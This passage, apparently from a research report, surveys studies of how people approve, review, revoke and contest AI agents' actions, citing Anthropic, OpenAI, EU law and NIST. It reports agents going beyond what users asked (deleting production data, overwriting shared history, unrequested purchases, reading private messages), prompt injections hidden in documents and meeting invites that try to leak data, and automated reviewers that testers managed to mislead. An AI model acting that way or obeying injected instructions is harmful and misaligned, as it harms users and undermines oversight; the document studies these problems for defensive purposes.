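Anthropic's third comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that share data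 with Anthropic.

### What a rejected plan shows

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands, but it doesn't show that they review plans well. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes in Claude Code, so a user who rejects two versions over matters of taste and accepts the third has rejected 67% of the plans they saw. If every task ended with an accepted plan, a 39% rate would mean about two rejections for every three tasks.

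The figure also doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones, or whether anyone read the accepted ones to the end. The rate can also differ a lot between products. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans successfully generated by an earlier system called HULA.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six described skimming or rushing, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

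### Experiments on plan review

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The researchers knew that the agent's plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. Between 75% and 97% of the people in each group judged correctly whether to trust the correct plans, but only 3% to 27% did so for the flawed ones. Average accuracy was about 50%, which is what people would have scored by trusting every plan.

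About half of the participants could edit the plans, and editing slightly lowered the plans' mean quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It improved the worst plan, which had combined two actions in one step and so caused the agent to miss a payment, but all three correct plans got worse. The participants were online workers offered a small bonus for good plans, and the agent was much weaker than current ones. People who know their own business would probably edit better, although a more capable agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

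Felder and colleagues then built a review screen, Waypoint, to address the problems they found in their interviews. It marks whether each assumption is based on evidence in the code, an outside source, a check that has not been done yet or nothing, and developers can attach comments to any part of the plan. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

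With Waypoint, developers made 83 separate requests and comments, compared with 54 for ordinary plans, and more of them concerned substance. For example, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times instead of 6. Agents carrying out the accepted plans followed 31 of 33 of the developers' requirements from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. However, the review loop, including the agent's revision time, took 18 minutes with Waypoint instead of 8.

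Developers did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a modest improvement. 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and they were more willing to let it proceed. The study can't show whether closer review produced better software, because every version passed the researchers' tests, including 16 that agents built without a plan.

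Confidence was just as poor a guide when people reviewed finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

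A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an analyst who catches an agent's mistake may likewise be no more careful than usual a couple of days later.

### Screens that show the consequence

People sometimes approve actions carelessly because the screen shows them nothing useful to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file-related incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, approving a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine.

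Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested screens for a harder case, in which a harmless-looking step completes something the user has forbidden. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

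Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
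| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction in their own words and the combined effect, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The person then decides whether that breaks the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed.

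Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than anyone would see at work, so people may have been unusually suspicious. Hossain and colleagues warn that approving out of habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. The statement on the screen must also be right. Their monitoring software raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

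In the renewal, such a screen could show the analyst that the plan would send the customer's usage records to an outside company. It would help with the discount only if the analyst's company supplied the limit, so that it could display "20% discount; your limit is 10%".

### Fewer prompts inside fixed limits

Another response is to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking more often can make a system less safe.

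A rough calculation with Anthropic's rates shows how asking for fewer approvals could stop more dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 500, the reviewer stops about 0.6 of the ten on average. If it asks about only 20, including eight of the dangerous ones, the 17% rate applies throughout and the reviewer stops about 1.4. That is more than twice as many but still few, so limits on the agent have to stop most of the dangerous actions.

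OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex reviewer, also recommends that a company first adjust the sandbox to cover common safe tasks, with narrow permissions such as running one test command, and then rely on review for the rest.

People may be reluctant to set firm limits, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only those that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

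The group with rules blocked the fewest of the seven extra actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that approved everything and 54% for the group with the automated reviewer. The difference from the automated-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the group with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about.

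Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the imagined money and messages were the participants' own and they could decide to extend the task. But in 24 of 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the agent should never take the action, they approved it when prompted. A company that sets a 10% discount limit avoids this problem, because the analyst can't relax the limit in the middle of a deal.

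### Automated review

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further by using a second model to answer most approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to respond 3 times instead of 720.

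The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and its developers don't expect this kind of system to ever provide guarantees. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it can't catch harm inside it.

The March 2026 version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly permit overwriting the code's shared history. In these cases the check misjudged the scope of an approval, and Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

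It therefore described the check as no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August Anthropic still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% result if people read one important change more carefully than the fiftieth routine prompt, which seems likely, though the experiment didn't test it.

### What an automated reviewer cannot supply

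An automated reviewer can make up for a person's lack of attention, but not for a lack of authority. Suppose the company uses a reviewer like Anthropic's to check its sales agent. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The analyst's request didn't mention a discount, so the reviewer would probably stop the 20% offer, which is already better than the analyst approving it with a single click. The agent would then ask the analyst, who would say yes, and the reviewer would have clear evidence of consent from someone who is allowed to approve only 10%.

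The reviewer needs the company's rules as well as the user's wishes. In OpenAI's design, a user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. If the company's policy reserved discounts above 10% for the director, the analyst's approval would not be enough.

OpenAI calls automated review in Codex "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI is referring to Codex's technical limits, but automated review doesn't expand the analyst's authority either. The reviewer could approve the 20% discount only if the director allowed it, for example through a standing rule that renewals above $500,000 may get 20% off.

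Without such a rule, the reviewer has to refer the offer to the director, who may not read it carefully either. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred all seven extra actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The director's screen should show the 20%, the analyst's 10% limit and the $60,000 difference, because a director who sees only "Send renewal offer?" has little reason to look further.

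## Challenging, withdrawing and reversing an approval

If nobody reads the renewal plan carefully, someone may notice the 20% discount only after the offer has gone out. What happens next depends on the approval's *contestability*, the ability of the approver, the organisation or an affected person to challenge the approval and obtain a remedy.

### Who can object, and to whom

Four people might object to the renewal, and they need different things:

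| Who objects | When | What they need to see | Whom they address | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst, who realises the discount isn't theirs to decide | Before clicking or soon after | Their 10% limit next to the plan's 20% | The director, through the approval screen | The director decides, or the approval lapses |
| The director, who has the right to decide | On learning of the offer | The offer, who approved it and under which rule | Whoever runs the agent | Stopping, withdrawing or adopting the offer |
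| A pricing specialist who thinks 20% is too generous | Before the director decides | The analysis behind the 20% | The director | A reasoned answer, but no veto |
| The customer, whose usage records went to a pricing service | On finding out | What left, where it went and on what basis | A contact point at the company | An explanation, deletion, perhaps compensation |

A yes-or-no prompt doesn't suit the analyst, because a "no" could make the agent drop a discount that the director would have allowed. The screen needs a third answer, "not mine to decide", that passes the question on. An analyst who notices the problem after approving should still be able to withdraw the approval. This requires no authority over discounts, because withdrawing an approval only reduces what the agent may do.

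An objection also has to reach the software that acts. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents act after an approval and stop after a rejection. Four publicly available workflows for n8n, an automation tool, carried out protected actions after the person chose "Reject". Conversely, 7 of 300 approvals never led to a finished action.

The director's main difficulty is finding out that an offer exceeded the 10% limit. Software that checked the limit could have blocked the offer, so an offer that went out probably passed through software that didn't check it. Even without that check, a daily list of the discounts the agent has offered, with the approvers' names, would help.

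*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a process for classifying company data that would also suit the pricing specialist. Several AI agents submit arguments for or against a classification, and each argument has a score and a source. A human reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the system recalculates the result each time. Nothing takes effect until the review ends, and an auditor can later recompute the result without running a model again. For the renewal, the specialist could add the argument that customers who got large discounts were going to renew anyway. The director should still make the decision, since a formula has no authority to set prices, but the stored argument would at least show that the director had the chance to consider it.

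### Why a challenge depends on the audit record

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for agent authorization from a review of 89 sources:

1. Every action traces back to verified people, not merely to a valid password.
2. Each delegation states what it permits, for whom, for how long and for what purpose.
3. Authority never grows as it passes down the chain.
4. Limits apply to what an agent can learn by combining sources, as well as to each source.
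5. Authority ends with the task, and people can revoke it earlier.
6. An independent control checks every call before it runs.
7. Tamper-resistant records link actions to people and let an investigator reconstruct what happened.

They argue that contestability depends on the records and not on the control that blocks calls, which can only allow or stop an action. Someone who thinks the agent acted wrongly has to establish who authorized what, on what basis, and which content influenced the agent. Without these records, the customer and the company can only argue from memory.

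The same applies to refusals. In one of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The system blocks the email and lets the user allow it once, narrow the agent's permissions or confirm the refusal. Similarly, if an outdated role table blocks a newly promoted director, the director needs to see which entry caused the refusal to get that entry corrected.

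Surapani and colleagues also give eight questions to ask before deploying an agent. Two concern challenges directly: whether revoking a task stops calls that are pending or under way, and whether a user can contest a completed action using a record that contains enough evidence to settle the matter. They write that most deployments cannot currently answer two others affirmatively:

- Does any action's authorization depend on the model being truthful about its intent?
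- Could any two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit that combination?

The wording is awkward because the safe answer to the first question is "no", but it presumably means that most companies can't rule the problem out. The renewal could fail on both counts if the mail tool accepts the agent's own note that "the director approved" and the agent is allowed to both read usage records and email outsiders.

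Surapani and colleagues don't report how many deployments they checked against these questions. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity-software company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They treat such industry figures as indicative only, but if this one is roughly right, many companies would struggle to investigate at least some challenges.

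### Queued, running and completed actions

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of an approval or grant before its effects are complete. Its effectiveness depends on how far the action has progressed.

A queued action is the easiest to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a cancellation window, for example 30 seconds, before a medium-risk action becomes final. A person could catch a misclick in that time, but a director would not hear about a discount. A company could easily hold unusual offers until the next morning. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* recommends that software keep the person's latest decision, with its conditions, attached to every pending action until there is evidence that the action ran or stopped.

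Withdrawing approval is harder once an action is running. Surapani and colleagues describe a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but revokes the task after 45 minutes. The system must refuse a query at minute 50, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credentials. A query already running at minute 45 needs a separate rule, which could be to discard the result. Stopping the renewal halfway might leave a 20% quote in the sales system with no email sent, so the software would also have to clean up the steps already completed.

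Revoking the approval of a completed action changes nothing about that action. It can only prevent the agent from relying on the approval again.

### When a revocation arrives but doesn't work

In larger systems, agents reach their tools through *gateways*, programs that check each call against permissions stored locally. A revocation has to reach every gateway that holds the old permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

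| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The message is in the queue |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has begun refusing calls and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

They count a revocation as complete only if

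*complete* = C0 ∧ (C4 at every gateway) ∧ (C5 at every gateway)

Evidence up to C3 is not enough, for the same reason that the sales agent's own log couldn't prove the director's approval. Those records look the same whether every gateway refuses further calls or one gateway never receives the message and lets a call through.

To measure the consequences, Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways and two receiving systems that each served four gateways. They revoked a permission and then sent 225 calls that the gateways should have refused. Each call would create a file or a database entry if it got through. Under normal conditions, none got through. When the researchers cut the connection between one receiving system and its gateways, that system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 calls took effect. After they restored the connection,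 the gateways refused every call again. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

The 112 calls were exactly those the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an incident rate.

They also tested revocation with a live agent running the older model GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks. When the revocation took full effect, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation did not reach the gateway, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs, and 145 of them changed something. An agent tends to give up when its calls are refused and otherwise keeps working.

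A dashboard displaying "revoked" at C2 or C3 would have misled the director in each of these failures. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact work could pause until the receipts arrive. An expiry time is a useful backup because a gateway with a working clock can enforce it without receiving any message.

### Undoing an action and compensating for it

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensation leaves the effect in place and tries to make up for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that companies classify each type of action in advance as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, based on its consequences. For example, restoring an old version of a file doesn't recall a software release that included the new one.

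The renewal has several effects, and they differ in how far the company can reverse them:

| Effect | Can the company undo it? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% quote in the sales system | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Nothing more needed |
| "20% confirmed" in the agent's memory | Yes, by correcting the note | Check orders that relied on it |
| The offer, emailed but not accepted | Partly, by withdrawing it | Explain the mistake and send a new offer |
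| The offer, accepted | Not alone, if the contract binds it | Honour the price or negotiate |
| Usage records sent to the pricing service | No | Ask for deletion, tell the customer, offer compensation |

Even if the company withdraws the emailed offer, the customer now knows the company was willing to consider $480,000, so a new offer at $540,000 will look like a price increase.

Sharing the usage records is a clearer example of an action the company can't reverse. Even if the pricing service deletes its copy and confirms this in writing, it may already have passed the records on or used them to improve its own product, and the company has few ways to check. Revoking the agent's permission would stop further transfers but wouldn't affect records already sent.

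Effects can also spread through later work. Surapani and colleagues describe PCAS, a research system that records which earlier steps led to each action. With such a record, the company could also find and correct the order for extra licences that reused the 20%.

A remedy is a new decision and may need its own approval. If the agent proposes a $20,000 credit to make up for the data transfer, the analyst may lack the authority to grant it, just as they lacked the authority to release the records. The agent also shouldn't treat the approval that caused the problem as permission to send apologies or corrections.

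*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends stronger checks before any action whose effects nobody can repair, because compensation is often a poor substitute. By that standard, the transfer of usage records deserved more scrutiny than the offer, even though the offer involved more money.

### How an outsider can bring a challenge

The customer can't use the company's internal screens and may not know that an AI agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes that each consequential action carry an identifier and that companies publish a contact point leading to that action's record, instead of a general feedback inbox. The company should state who reviews challenges, what evidence it keeps and which remedies it offers. The renewal email could include a reference number, for instance, but the customer would also need a notice about the data transfer, because nothing in the email would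 reveal it.

The evidence has to last until the affected person discovers the problem. If the agent sends the records in March, the customer finds out in June and the company deletes its logs after 60 days, the customer can complain but would have little evidence. Keeping everything forever would create a privacy problem. The proposal is to set retention periods by type of action and to preserve the relevant evidence when a dispute begins.

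Published material on agents rarely describes how to challenge, withdraw or reverse an approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 papers, manuals and similar documents and found that 40 clearly described how agents use tools. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how to contest it, though that document concerned contestable AI in general, not a running agent. The counts are rough because one person did most of the coding and the sample was not representative. Companies may also have complaint procedures that these documents don't mention.

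Even with a contact point, the customer depends on the company to explain its own record. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. A record is independently challengeable if an outsider can reconstruct and dispute the basis for a decision, and its later status, without relying on any unrecorded link that only the producer can supply. For the data transfer, the record would have to link the exact files sent, the rule that supposedly allowed it and the approval for that transfer. The record fails the test if the company has to explain that "approved" in one system refers to a file in another.

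Tiltack and colleagues developed a design for publishing AI-assisted claims, such as those in research papers or news reports, that never overwrites an entry. Challenges, corrections and withdrawals become new entries that refer to the old ones. If software can't establish the current status, it has to show that the status is unknown instead of displaying an outdated "approved". Tiltack and colleagues have checked the logic in computer models covering 110,764 possible states, but nobody has yet evaluated the design in real use. The design also can't guarantee that the history an outsider receives includes every event.

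### Rights under EU law

Some people affected by automated decisions in the European Union have legal rights to challenge them. The renewal probably triggers none of the rights below, because they protect individuals against decisions that seriously affect them. A better example is a bank employee who clicks "approve" on an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

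Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the employee's click takes a decision outside it only if the employee genuinely decides. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who can only confirm the bank's refusals therefore wouldn't take them outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

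Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, reads it as a prohibition with limited exceptions and reports that the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text member states were discussing in March 2026 appeared to drop the change.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

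*The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in a Polish law journal, raises the question of whether Article 86 covers partly automated decisions. The wording suggests that it does, because it does not include the word "solely". The applicant would then still have a right to an explanation, even if the bank employee's approval were careful enough to take the refusal outside Article 22.

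It is unclear when people can use this right. The amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. It doesn't postpone Article 86, but that article applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 also doesn't entitle the loan applicant to a new decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations to detect errors and challenge unfair outcomes, and calls for explanations to be linked to enforcement and redress. The GDPR may help, since it separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites an opinion by an adviser to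 the Court of Justice that this includes the reasons for a particular result. Knowing that the bank used an outdated address, for example, would give the loan applicant a specific error to contest.

### Can anyone rely on an approval that others may challenge?

Suppose the customer accepts the renewal and turns down a competitor. If the pricing specialist, the director or an auditor could cancel the discount at any time in the next three years, the customer would have been unwise to rely on it. Other customers would start to demand extra guarantees, and the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agent.

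This is a good argument against unlimited reversal, but most challenges don't require it. The customer's complaint about its usage records can end in deletion and compensation without changing the price. The director can withdraw the agent's permission to offer 20% again and keep the signed contract in force. The specialist's objection may lead only to a better analysis next time.

Deadlines can differ accordingly. The company could let its staff stop an offer at any time before the customer accepts it, and take requests for explanation or compensation for as long as it keeps the records. After acceptance, the rules on apparent authority determine whether the customer can hold the company to the price, and an internal challenge can't remove any protection those rules give the customer.

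Records that keep every entry also help people who relied on an approval. If the director withdraws an approval in May, a record that only changes from "approved" to "withdrawn" would make a customer's acceptance in April look careless. With Tiltack and colleagues' approach, the customer could show that the approval was still in force in April.

Someone still has to bear the loss when an approval was wrong and another person reasonably relied on it. In the renewal, the company should usually bear it, because it chose the agent, designed the approval screen and could have checked the analyst's limit before the offer went out.

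## What regulators and companies ask of the person who signs off

A company that must bear the loss from a bad approval has good reason to choose its approvers carefully. Regulators and software companies have published rules and advice relevant to this choice. Some call for an approver with the right to decide, the competence to judge or the power to stop the action, while others call only for someone to be there to answer.

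### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. This duty remains in the consolidated text of July 2026, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

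Article 26 doesn't explain what the overseer needs authority over. The best clue is the European Commission's *Article 14*, which tells providers what their systems must enable overseers to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it runs
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
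- bring the system to a safe halt

The first three concern competence, and the last two concern the power to stop. None concerns the right to approve what the system recommends. Suppose a bank employee can reject any recommendation but may approve loans only up to €20,000. If that employee approves a loan of €50,000, the bank has broken its own rules but arguably neither article. "Necessary" authority could also be read more broadly, to include the right to make the decision at hand. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle which reading is correct.

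The Act is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, for example matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The clearest requirement that an approver have the power to decide applies when police use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need authorization from a court, or from an administrative body whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, but don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. Each use must be limited to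 what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The 48-hour allowance weakens this rule, because officers may already have seen the result before the refusal and will still remember it after the data is deleted.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start at December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 and leaves the design alone could avoid the duties indefinitely, although data protection law would still apply. Systems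 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation softened a related duty that already applies. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate, and now have to take measures to help them develop that literacy.

The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions the division of labour between providers and deployers. It argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Telling a bank employee about automation bias will probably achieve little if the bank expects a decision every 30 seconds.

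The Act wouldn't help with the three-year renewal even after 2027, since an agent that drafts sales offers is probably not a high-risk system.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's project

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework specifically for AI agents on January 22 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework recommends measures but doesn't impose legal duties.

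One of its four parts is about making humans "meaningfully accountable". According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies should allocate responsibilities among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and use contracts to do the same with outside suppliers. They should define the checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and counter automation bias with regular audits and real-time monitoring. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user.

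Allocating responsibility comes closer to establishing who has the right to decide than anything in the AI Act's general oversight duties, but a company can allocate it too broadly. If the software company makes "the sales team" responsible for pricing, it still hasn't established whether an analyst may give a 20% discount.

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, Singapore updated the framework on May 20 with best practices and case studies, including some on automation bias and multi-agent systems. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* calls this version 1.5. One of the firm's lawyers contributed to the additions.

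The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage, but it has asked more precise questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, asked the public how:

- an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action
- companies should handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf
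- software can bind an agent's identity to a human's when a human approves an action
- a company can trace an action back to a human authorization that nobody can later deny

The third and fourth questions concern approvals directly, but answering them would establish only who approved, not whether that person had the right to approve. The first two come closer to establishing that right, provided that NIST traces the agent's authority back to what the approver was entitled to delegate. Booth and colleagues don't ask whether the approver is competent.

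The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On October 27, NIST published a set of design principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). In November, the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as at the comment stage on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description. It plans to eventually build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. The first phase covers agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it might exclude a customer's purchasing agent.

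### How Claude Code decides what a user has authorized

While regulators consult, the companies that make agents have had to define authorization in working software. Claude Code's automatic mode is the best documented example. Anthropic described its design in March 2026. The software sorts each action into one of three groups:

1. Reading and searching files runs without review, as does anything a narrow standing rule allows.
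2. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a second model. This includes shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents.

The second model first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. It reasons through the case at length only if the quick answer is to block. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the longer reasoning removed nearly all of these errors, but also let more dangerous actions through.

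The model judges what the user authorized from the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that the user already agreed. It interprets the user's words narrowly, treating "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. When a user said "clean up old branches" and an agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, the request was too vague to authorize the deletion, since the user may have meant only their local copies.

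In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. The check should block this, partly because the job could belong to someone else. Several default rules also protect other people, for instance by blocking changes to shared resources. These rules are a rough substitute for determining who has the right to decide, but they are based on the type of action. A user who plainly asks for a blocked action can supply the missing consent, and the check doesn't test whether that user was entitled to give it.

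A subagent receives the lead agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so the check reviews each task when the lead agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks a person. Any user can respond, but if none is present, the program ends.

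Anthropic sets the instructions for interpreting consent, and they are the same for every customer. Customers can change only which systems count as trusted, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, only the code repository in use counts as trusted. Switching to automatic mode suspends standing rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as blanket permission for shell commands. A company could add a block on offers above 10%, but it would also need a reliable way to identify the user to the check as an analyst or the director.

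In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, a user who overrides the automated reviewer approves only one retry of the exact action, and company policy can forbid even that. This approval is narrower than consent that a model infers from a conversation, but neither product checks on its own whether the person has the right to approve.

### Amazon's advice on standing approvals

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises customers who build their own agents to let the agents read without approval, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and set stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval may involve several reviewers or a separate channel.

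AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work, but notes that they move human judgement from the moment of action to the moment when someone writes the rule. It sets four conditions:

- Each standing approval covers one specific command, form of request or resource.
- Riskier operations don't qualify, or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.
- The company can audit every standing approval.
- The company can revoke it.

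AWS tells customers never to issue a "wildcard" approval, which allows every future operation of a given type. For the renewal, "send this customer offers from the standard template at up to 10% off" would meet the first condition, but "send offers" would not. By the same standard, many of the standing rules that Claude Code users had written were far too broad.

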